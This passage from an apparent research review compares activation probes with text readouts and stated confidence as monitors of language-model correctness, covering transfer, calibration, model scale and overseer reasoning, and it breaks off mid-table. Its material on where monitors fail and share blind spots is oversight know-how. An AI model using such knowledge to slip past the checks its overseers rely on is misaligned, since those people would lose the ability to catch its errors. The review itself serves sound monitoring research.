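The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but its score fell much more on new subjects. Excluding GSM8K, the probe beat both the text classifier and stated confidence in 22 of 24 combinations of model and new dataset. The exceptions were Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals, where the text classifier scored 0.622 and the probe 0.586, and Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835. Stated confidence was a weak baseline for some of the other models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored almost exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets, the score a model would get by stating the same number every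 time.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the trivia probe's failure on GSM8K shows a difference between factual and arithmetic correctness. That seems doubtful, since the probe did well on simple arithmetic. GSM8K problems take several steps, and a probe applied before the first step has no information about how those steps will turn out.

When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on one of the narrower datasets instead of TriviaQA, the probes transferred much less reliably, and the directions from different datasets were mostly orthogonal. TriviaQA covers many subjects, so cues that work for only one of them are less useful to a probe trained on it.

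### Labels that remove a shortcut

If wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer than right ones, a probe can learn to detect length. It will then fail on a dataset where length and correctness are unrelated. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by changing the labels. They added "True" or "False" after the model's answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct.

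| Model's answer | Word added | Label for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Match |
| Right | False | Mismatch |
| Wrong | True | Mismatch |
| Wrong | False | Match |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four classes, so half of the wrong answers are labeled "match" and half "mismatch", and the same is true of the right answers. An answer's length alone therefore doesn't help predict the label, even if most long answers are wrong, and neither does the added word alone. To do better than chance, a probe has to combine the word with some information about the answer.

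But the probe could still be using the answer's length. Suppose 70 per cent of short answers are right and 70 per cent of long ones are wrong. A probe that predicts "match" for a short answer with "True" or a long answer with "False", and "mismatch" otherwise, will be right 70 per cent of the time. The labels prevent a probe from succeeding on length alone, but not from combining length with the added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their main probe, a small neural network, can learn this combination from length and the added word, whereas a linear probe cannot.

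They trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. The last column below is for a neural network trained in the usual way, on right and wrong answers with no added word. The linear probe is linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for how the hidden-state values vary together.

| Model | Test set | Four classes, neural network | Four classes, linear | Right or wrong, neural network |
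|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

The neural network trained with four classes beat the one trained with the usual labels in five of the six transfers. On TriviaQA itself, the usual labels had given better results for two of the three models, which fits the idea that training on them favors cues specific to one dataset. The linear probe with four classes also beat the neural network with the usual labels in five of six cases. The linear probe can't construct the combined shortcut, so that shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

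However, the labels may not be the cause. The four-class probes use the hidden state at the added word, while the usual probes use the one at the end of the answer. Adding "True" may lead the model to assess its answer, which could make the hidden state more informative whatever the labels are. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the four-class neural networks at the end of the answer on TriviaQA, only the one for Gemma worked well. The AUROCs also measure slightly different things, because one kind of probe predicts matches and the other predicts correctness. Training a probe on ordinary labels at the added word would separate the effect of the labels from that of the added word. The study has no text readout, so it can inform how to train a probe but does not show whether text would transfer better.

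### When the ranking survives and the scale does not

Xi and colleagues trained a probe and two alternatives on the same TriviaQA questions, then tested all three on the same new data. One alternative was stated confidence, rescaled with isotonic regression. The other was a logistic classifier that used the length of the trace, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, and its columns for new data give averages over three new factual datasets.

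| Readout | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, new data | ECE, trivia | ECE, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled stated confidence | 0.825 | 0.714 | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Classifier with four inputs | 0.858 | 0.697 | 0.042 | 0.332 |
| Probe | 0.948 | 0.815 | 0.015 | 0.056 |

All three readouts lost between 0.11 and 0.16 in AUROC on the new datasets, so the probe's ranking was no more robust than the others. The probe stayed ahead because its AUROC was higher to begin with. The readouts differed much more in calibration. Qwen3-14B answered 73 per cent of the trivia questions correctly, but only 44, 27 and 7 per cent on the new datasets. The model kept stating high confidence, and a correction fitted to trivia was far too small for questions it nearly always got wrong. The probe's estimates fell along with the model's accuracy, presumably because unfamiliar questions produce noticeably different hidden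 states.

On maths, the calibration results reversed. Xi and colleagues applied the trivia probe to MATH-500, where the model was right 94 per cent of the time. They scored only the 70 per cent of traces with a usable stated confidence. The probe still ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638, but its ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045 for stated confidence. If the probe's estimates were too low throughout, they averaged about 0.55, which would suit a much harder set of questions. Stated confidence had little room to be overconfident, because a model that always says 95 per cent is well calibrated when it is right 94 per cent of the time.

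Timing is the most likely reason that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe failed on GSM8K. The probe that ranked maths answers well was also trained on trivia, but it used a hidden state from after the model had worked through the problem. The studies also differ in their models, maths datasets and types of probe, so this explanation is not certain.

The part of the signal that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones seems to carry over less well. In comparisons between attempts at the same question, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.743 on trivia and 0.700 on EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions. It fell to 0.587 on NQ-open, which uses questions people typed into Google, and to 0.561 on SimpleQA, which uses very obscure questions. Stated confidence scored 0.558 on NQ-open and 0.576 on SimpleQA.

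### Forecasts and competition maths

Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with other signals on news forecasts and maths. In the forecasting rows below, the alternative is the model's stated confidence. In the maths rows, it is whichever non-probe signal did best on that measure.

| Model | Test data | AUROC, probe | AUROC, alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
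| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Forecasts, as in training | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Sky Sports | Not given | Not given | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Al Jazeera | Not given | 0.587 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B | Competition maths | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
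| Qwen3-8B with calibration training | Competition maths | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

On familiar forecasts, the 8-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. When the model stated 0.75, it was right 44 per cent of the time. The probe was well calibrated across the whole range, but it had learned how often the model is right from forecasts marked right or wrong, and the stated confidence had not been corrected in this way.

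Much of either readout's ranking ability may come from the prompt. The model was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the supplied news articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they didn't, so a readout could rank answers quite well by detecting whether the articles answer the question. The Sky Sports questions came without articles and so lack that cue.

On the two unseen news sources, the probe and stated confidence can be compared only on calibration. The probe remained better calibrated on both, but its lead in ECE shrank from 0.049 to 0.025 on Sky Sports and 0.038 on Al Jazeera. The probe was somewhat worse calibrated on Sky Sports than on familiar forecasts, while stated confidence was no worse. Stated confidence ranked the Al Jazeera answers poorly, but without an AUROC for the probe on the same questions, we can't tell whether the probe ranked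 them better.

The GLM rows cover forecasts of the familiar kind, made by models with no forecasting training. Both probes were far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but their advantage in ranking is clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe led by 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149, after Sarfati and colleagues removed traces that revealed a stated probability early. For GLM-4.7-Flash, removing traces with a drafted answer reduced the probe's lead from 0.099 to 0.055, and the interval included zero.

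For maths, the probes were trained on about 4,000 problems from the MATH collection and tested on AIME and AMC competition problems. The two sets are similar in kind, so the shift is smaller than from trivia to maths. Before any calibration training, the probe was clearly ahead on both ranking and calibration. After DCPO training, which rewards accuracy and calibration separately, the probe still ranked answers better, by 0.064 (interval 0.023 to 0.109), but rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated. The paper gives the difference in ECE as 0.040, although the two values it reports differ by only 0.018.

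Two features of this test could raise the scores. AIME problems are much harder than AMC problems, so a readout can score better by recognising which competition a problem comes from. Sarfati and colleagues also stopped each response at 3,000 tokens and included all 580 attempts in the test. If some were unfinished and counted as wrong, the probe could have identified them easily. It uses the hidden state just before the boxed answer, and an unfinished response has no boxed answer, so its last hidden state would come from the middle of a calculation. Token probabilities would not show as directly that a response was unfinished.

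### Comparisons under the same shift

These studies contain six comparisons of a probe and a text readout on the same new data. The third column shows whether the text readout also used marked answers, for training or rescaling.

| New data | Text readout | Used marked answers? | Better ranking | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts, before answering | Stated confidence | No | Probe, with one exception | Not measured |
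| Other facts, before answering | Question-text classifier | Yes | Probe, with one exception | Not measured |
| Other facts, after reasoning | Rescaled stated confidence | Yes | Probe | Probe |
| MATH-500, after trivia | Stated confidence | No | Probe | Stated confidence |
| Two news sources | Stated confidence | No | Not compared | Probe |
| Competition maths, after calibration training | Rescaled stated confidence | Yes | Probe | Stated confidence |

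The probes' advantage is fairly consistent for ranking but not for calibration. However, none of these text readouts uses the content of the reasoning. Xi and colleagues' classifier comes closest, and it only counts hesitations and measures length. A model fine-tuned to read the reasoning, or a strong language model, could transfer better than any of them.

### A strong reader with no training

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared a strong reader, GPT-5.2 prompted to read reasoning traces, with three kinds of probe and a TF-IDF word-count classifier. None of their nine tasks involves predicting correctness. Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting whether a hint or a user's opinion influenced it, or judging how a trace compares with the model's other traces on the same question. They picked tasks on which GPT-5.2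 fell short out of distribution, so a poor result for the reader partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

The score on each of the seven main tasks is the share of positive cases a method catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. A method that gets 80 per cent of each right scores 0.64, guessing scores 0.25, and answering "yes" every time scores 0. Averaged over the seven tasks, the probes and TF-IDF all scored higher than GPT-5.2 on new data.

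The probes' largest advantage was in predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Probes trained on other subjects had an AUROC above 0.90 on maths puzzles, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" in at least 93 per cent of cases, although Qwen stopped within 100 tokens in only half of them. Ivanova and colleagues had chosen points just before Qwen restated its answer, where it looked ready to finish even if it went on checking for much longer.

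Other tasks gave different results. In one, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and each method had to detect whether the model had merely deferred to the professor. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.77 on the original questions to 0.46 on questions about everyday physical tasks, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.65 to 0.40. A probe with attention pooling scored highest on the new questions, at 0.67. GPT-5.2 had received no training examples, so its drop can't come from cues it learned on the first dataset. The new questions may have been harder to judge, or the cut-off for a positive verdict may not have suited them.

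The task closest to stated confidence was to predict, from a reasoning trace, whether the model would then state higher or lower confidence than it usually did on that question. This was hard for every method, and none scored above 0.48 even on familiar data. On new data, the scores of the probes and TF-IDF fell nearly to zero, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-5.2's score fell less. The attention probe still had an AUROC of 0.6, so it ranked traces slightly better than chance but used the wrong cut-off.

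TF-IDF is a text readout, so its success is evidence in favour of using text. These results also partly measure the benefit of training, because probes and TF-IDF were trained on up to 46,160 labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful or none. Ivanova and colleagues make this point and do not conclude that probes are better for monitoring reasoning.

### Predicting how undecided a model is

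One of the nine tasks asks how uncertain Qwen3-32B is about its answer partway through a trace. The target is the entropy of its answer distribution, so it measures indecision, not correctness. Ivanova and colleagues constructed it as follows:

1. Cut the trace at the end of a sentence and add "So, the answer is:".
2. Read the model's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to 1.
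3. Compute the entropy, which reaches 1.39 when all four options are equally likely.

The method predicts this number from the trace up to the cut or from its activations. The training data were 12,247 cuts from 43 questions, nearly all of them graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The familiar test used 10 more questions of the same kind. The test on new data used 32 questions from medical exams, logic puzzles, reading comprehension and a scenario about blackmail.

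The score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and larger errors than that give a negative score. The table gives the median R² over the four new datasets.

| Method | R², familiar questions | R², new data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| GPT-5.2, a few examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |

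TF-IDF scored 0.15 on familiar questions, where the other two kinds of probe scored below zero. Every method had a negative median score on new data.

Ivanova and colleagues suspect a calibration failure. The average entropy was 0.45 on the logic puzzles but only 0.03 on reading comprehension, where the model nearly always settled on one answer. When the true entropies vary so little, even a small constant error can make R² very negative. Suppose they are 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and a probe predicts 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The probe ranks them perfectly and each prediction is too high by the same 0.20, but R² is −23.

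GPT-5.2's very poor scores without examples support their explanation, since it had no training set whose peculiarities it could have learned. But a method that had completely lost the ranking could also produce these negative R² scores. A rank correlation within each new dataset would show whether the ranking was preserved. The target also depends somewhat on the prompt's wording. When Ivanova and colleagues replaced "So, the answer is:" with phrases of similar meaning, the rank correlation between the resulting entropies averaged only 0.62, so even a good readout of the model's indecision would match any one version imperfectly.

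## Does the comparison change with model size and family?

Developers replace models often, so a readout also has to work on new models. This raises the separate questions of whether probes become more accurate as models grow, whether a readout trained for one model works on another, and whether a model's hidden states contain information about its correctness that no other reader could work out from its text. If larger models simply know more, for example, a probe on a larger model will catch more false statements, but so will a larger text reader, and the comparison between the two may not change.

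### Probes on larger models

The best controlled series comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with up to a million labels for each model. One task was to separate true statements from false ones, such as which branch of the armed forces someone served in. For Qwen2.5 models with N billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer had an error (1 − AUROC) of about:

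E = 0.15 × N^−0.22

Each doubling of model size cuts the error by about 14 per cent. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The rate varies by family, from 7 per cent per doubling for Ministral-3 to 24 per cent for Qwen3.5. Larger models also need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, while the largest needed 240. A study with only a few hundred labels will therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

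The probes measure how well a model can judge statements it did not write, an ability that should improve as models learn more facts. Wu and Wei did not test a text reader, but text readouts can also improve with size. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at judging their own answers.

The evidence is less clear when a probe predicts the model's own success. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model was about to recall a fact. In Pythia, a series of models trained on the same kind of data, AUROC rose from 0.55 at 70 million parameters to 0.84 at 1.4 billion, then stayed at about 0.85 up to 12 billion. In Gemma 2, it was 0.90 at both 2 and 9 billion. The signal seems to require a minimum model size and then level off. But the probes only had to distinguish facts whose words the model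 ranked near the top of its vocabulary from facts whose words it ranked near the bottom, which may be too easy to show differences between the larger models.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that probes for Qwen2.5 on maths scored lowest on the mid-sized models. Their AUROC was 0.953 at 3 billion parameters, 0.669 at 7 billion, 0.762 at 14 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion. These scores are unreliable because they come from cross-validation on only 100 problems. The probe for the 1.5-billion model scored 0.918 in cross-validation but 0.724 on 200 new problems, and the paper gives no such check for the three largest models. The 72-billion model also solved only 33 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 per cent for the 3-billion model. That is so implausible that many of the larger model's answers may have been cut off or misgraded, which a probe could easily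 detect.

### The lead over other signals

None of these series shows whether probes improve relative to other readouts as models grow. Subhnil and colleagues found that probes led their text reader by almost the same margin at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of sizes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write long factual answers, used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark invented names, dates and citations, and trained probes to flag them. The table compares their linear probes with the best of three untrained signals: perplexity and entropy, which use token probabilities, and semantic entropy.

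| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, best other signal | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| Trivia | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| Maths (MATH) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The probe improved relative to the other signals on all four tests, going from slightly behind to clearly ahead on trivia and maths. On three of the four, this was mainly because the other signals got worse. Size may not be the cause, since the two models come from different Llama releases and were trained differently. None of the other signals involves checking the answer against knowledge of the subject, so we can't tell from the table how a strong text reader would have done.

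Text readers may have an easier time with small models. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models write the conclusions that follow from a set of premises. At 4 billion parameters, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text. A larger model's mistakes are probably less obvious.

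Most studies that compare readouts use open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and only a few use models with more than 100 billion. The largest of these models is DeepSeek-R1, on which Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to predict which answer the model would choose, not whether that answer was correct. Outside researchers generally cannot probe the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

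### Differences between families

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much a probe can predict about a model's errors beyond what its output confidence already indicates. The errors are poor next-word predictions on Wikipedia text, not wrong answers to questions. The method works as follows:

1. For each token, record the loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Also record the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden-state vector.
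2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the other two numbers, and label each token by whether its loss was above or below the prediction.
3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at one layer.
4. On new text, remove from both the probe's score and the loss whatever the top probability and the vector's length can predict, using ranks. Then correlate what is left.

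Suppose the model gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 in two places. The loss is 0.11 in the first, where that choice is the actual next token, and 4.6 in the second, where the actual next token is one the model gave a probability of 0.01. The model's confidence is the same in both places, so a probe can tell them apart only by using other information.

For GPT-2, controlling for confidence lowered the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the correlation fell by 60 per cent on average. A stricter version of this control also removes whatever a small neural network can predict from the model's last layer.

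| Model | Correlation without confidence | Also without the last layer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.237 | 0.103 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
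| Pythia 12B | 0.238 | 0.097 |

Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as no usable signal. By that standard, the signal is missing from the two larger Llama models and from Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, but present in every Qwen 2.5 model from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Size doesn't determine whether a model has the signal, since Pythia 1.4B lacks it while smaller and larger Pythia models have it.

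The paper's title overstates the role of architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden-state size, yet only Mistral keeps the signal, so training must also matter. Pythia 1.4B had the signal early in training, with a correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 steps, but lost it later while its next-word predictions kept improving.

These results probably do not carry over to whole answers. Carmichael's test found almost no signal left in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, yet a linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on the same model beat every token-probability signal at finding invented entities in long answers. In the cybersecurity study by Li and colleagues, activations also added more for Llama 3.1 8B than for Qwen2.5 7B on both tasks.

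The practical benefit is small even for next-word prediction. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20 per cent of GPT-2's tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9 per cent of all errors. For a monitor that flagged tokens at random, the figure would have been 13.0 per cent. Carmichael also reports that probes catch about one in eight errors that confidence misses in question answering, but did not compute a random baseline for that task. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, and Carmichael says the situation at frontier scale is unknown.

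### Readouts that work for several models

A probe trained on one model's hidden states generally can't be used on another's, because the same position in the vector means something different there. But a model with a trained probe can process text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a detector for each model on that model's answers, then ran it on the other models' answers. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score from the detector trained for the model that wrote the answers.

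These detectors also use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the model's weights, so they are not strictly probes. Larger detectors did better on every model's answers, although they also had more adapter parameters. Answers from larger models were harder to judge, probably because a small detector lacks the knowledge needed to check them. An overseer who has only a small model to read a large model's answers has the same problem.

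In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used the activations of a second model, the observer, instead of those of the model that wrote the response. The observer processes the source documents, the question and the finished response. A linear probe then uses the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response, to predict whether the response contains anything the documents do not support. On RAGTruth, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter observer. When the researchers removed one of the six writing models from the training data, the probe's AUROC on that model's responses fell by at most about 0.02.

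Some of that score comes from recognising the kind of task, a shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found in the same collection, but the probes still scored 0.77 to 0.88 within each kind of task. The observer has no information about the writing model beyond its text, so much of what a probe detects may be a judgement of the content rather than a trace of the writing model's uncertainty. This is more likely here than with other errors, because the documents and the response contain everything needed to decide whether the documents support the response. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on the writing model's own hidden states, so we don't know how its score would compare.

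They also asked each observer directly whether the response was unsupported. The answers had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, which they take as evidence that the hidden state contains something the verdict does not. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, whereas the verdict came from a single untuned prompt. LettuceDetect, a text reader trained on the same collection, scored 0.864, only 0.030 below the best probe. Averaging LettuceDetect's scores with the probe's raised AUROC to 0.924, so the two methods made partly different mistakes.

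Text readers can cover several models as well. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge eight models' answers to MMLU questions, then tested this general reader on two models whose answers were not in its training data. On Phi-3-mini's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a reader trained only on that model's answers. On Qwen3-32B's answers, the general reader and the one trained only on that model tied at about 0.88. The general reader had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain its lead on Phi-3-mini, but it evidently didn't need examples from the model it was judging.

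The general reader also judged Llama3-70B's answers far better than that much larger model did itself, with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584 for Llama's own yes-or-no judgement. However, Llama had no training for this task, and the reader's training data included Llama's answers. A new dataset caused more problems for the general reader than a new model did. On trivia, it ranked answers as well as a reader trained on trivia (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibration with 5 per cent of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

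### Privileged self-knowledge

If other models can judge a model's uncertainty well, its own activations may offer nothing special. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model has privileged access to its own state if it can report on that state better than another model with the same external information.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. They fine-tuned each model to predict which questions A could answer, and did the same for B. For A's answers, both starting models gave an AUROC of 0.863. For B's answers, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846.

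Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and found no advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. When the models saw Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge. To remove the effect of that knowledge, they then showed the models only the questions. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. But Llama answers 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would have done about as well. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge.

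*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test using activations. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, either from its own hidden states for the question or from another model's. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On full test sets, the model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage over another model's.

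The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage for probes trained on a model's own hidden states. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about three quarters of the maths questions and four fifths of the factual ones. If Gemma answers a factual question correctly, Llama probably does too, so information in Gemma's hidden states that predicts its own success also helps to predict Llama's. The researchers therefore tested the same trained probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states did better than one on the other model's for factual questions, but not for maths. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact.

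The advantage of a model's own probe is real but small. With Qwen-3-32B included, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on trivia, averaged over layers. The reported figures imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to chance. Selecting these questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. In training, signs that Gemma knows a fact usually mean that Llama knows it too, but on the selected questions Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but on ordinary questions an overseer would gain almost nothing by using a model's own hidden states instead of another model's.

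*HARISSA* (2026) points to a larger advantage for the probe on medical exam questions. A probe on the model's hidden state before it answered had an AUROC of 0.63, while a small text classifier given the same question scored 0.53. But the classifier, ModernBERT, may just have less medical knowledge than the model. A probe on another language model, which Ashuach and colleagues used, would be a fairer comparison.

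Other studies test whether models can predict their own behaviour, not whether their answers are correct. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour, and neither was better at predicting itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that even a clear advantage in self-prediction may come from differences in the models' training rather than introspection.

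Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, so they could not detect anything that arises while a model reasons or writes its answer. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of repeated errors, both models could read the answer, and the original model's hidden states helped mainly when the second model was small.

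## What should an overseer conclude when the two disagree?

Suppose a model answers a medical question confidently, while a probe gives the answer a 30 per cent chance of being correct. The model may have guessed, or the probe may have responded to the difficulty of a question that the model answered correctly. An overseer needs to know how often such answers are wrong and which further check would distinguish the two explanations.

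### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. A text readout and a probe each flag 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 15 per cent of the right ones. What an overseer should conclude from a disagreement depends on how often the two methods flag the same answers.

The two readouts' errors are independent given correctness if, among wrong answers and among right ones, one readout is equally likely to flag an answer whether or not the other does. Both then flag 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the wrong answers (72) and 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent of the right ones (18). So 72 of the 90 answers with two flags, or 80 per cent, are wrong. The table shows how many answers are wrong in each group. In its middle column, the flags have a correlation of 0.5 both among the wrong answers and among the right ones.

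| Flags | Independent | Partly dependent | Always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 72 of 90 (80%) | 96 of 165 (58%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |
| One | 96 of 300 (32%) | 48 of 150 (32%) | No such answers |
| None | 32 of 610 (5%) | 56 of 685 (8%) | 80 of 760 (11%) |

If the readouts always agree, the second adds nothing to the first. If they are partly dependent, they disagree half as often as independent ones would, but the answers they disagree on are just as likely to be wrong. Agreement is less informative, because when both flag an answer, the chance that it is wrong is 58 per cent instead of 80.

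The two readouts may also be more strongly correlated among wrong answers, for example because both miss the same confident mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 among the wrong answers and none among the right ones, they would disagree on 252 answers, of which 48 would be wrong. That is 19 per cent, almost the same as the error rate for all 1,000 answers, so a disagreement would give almost no information about whether an answer is wrong.

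It also matters which readout flagged the answer. If the probe were better, flagging 70 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, and the two readouts' errors were independent, an answer that only the probe flagged would be wrong 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one that only the text readout flagged.

Adding more readouts helps less if they share blind spots. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a limit on how much they can help. If 40 of the 200 wrong answers would pass every possible check, even checks that reject all the other wrong answers and no right ones would leave 840 answers, of which 40 (4.8 per cent) are wrong.

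### Confident text and a low probe score

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model guessed, and the text gives no sign of it | Ask the question several more times | The answers vary |
| The model makes the same mistake every time | Verify the answer from an outside source | The answer is wrong although the samples agree |
| The probe responds to difficulty | Score several answers to the same question | Right and wrong answers all score low |
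| The data are unfamiliar to the probe | Grade a sample from the same source | The probe flags many right answers |

A low probe score can mean only that language models in general find the question hard, rather than reflect something particular to this model's internal state. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested signals that might predict when a model would fail to retrieve an answer. On the Chinese part of the test, four measures of an item's difficulty predicted failure better than any probe did, and so did the average failure rate of five other models on the same item.

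Asking the model again is easy, but it can't expose a mistake that the model repeats. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied confident errors as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* did, by changing the prompt around questions that a model reliably answers correctly. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate.

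With the new prompts, the three models got about 4 to 14 per cent of these questions wrong. Of the errors from the most natural prompts, 9 to 43 per cent were made with certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The measures were token probabilities and semantic entropy, so the study does not show that the models also stated high confidence.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models still had the relevant knowledge by shifting their hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On trivia, this corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on questions the model had known the answer to, compared with 5 to 7 per cent on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference supports their classification of the errors, although most errors of both kinds remained.

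Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on average but poorly on confident errors. A linear probe did almost as well on the confident errors as on the rest, so a low probe score is worth investigating even when repeated answers agree. A second model is a promising check, because the errors of any two models overlapped by only 9 to 16 per cent on questions both could answer. Rewording the prompt is less reliable, because confident errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors did.

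*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them and whether their tokens have high probability, and uses these categories to predict which check can catch each kind.

| Wrong answer | Resampling | Token probabilities | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
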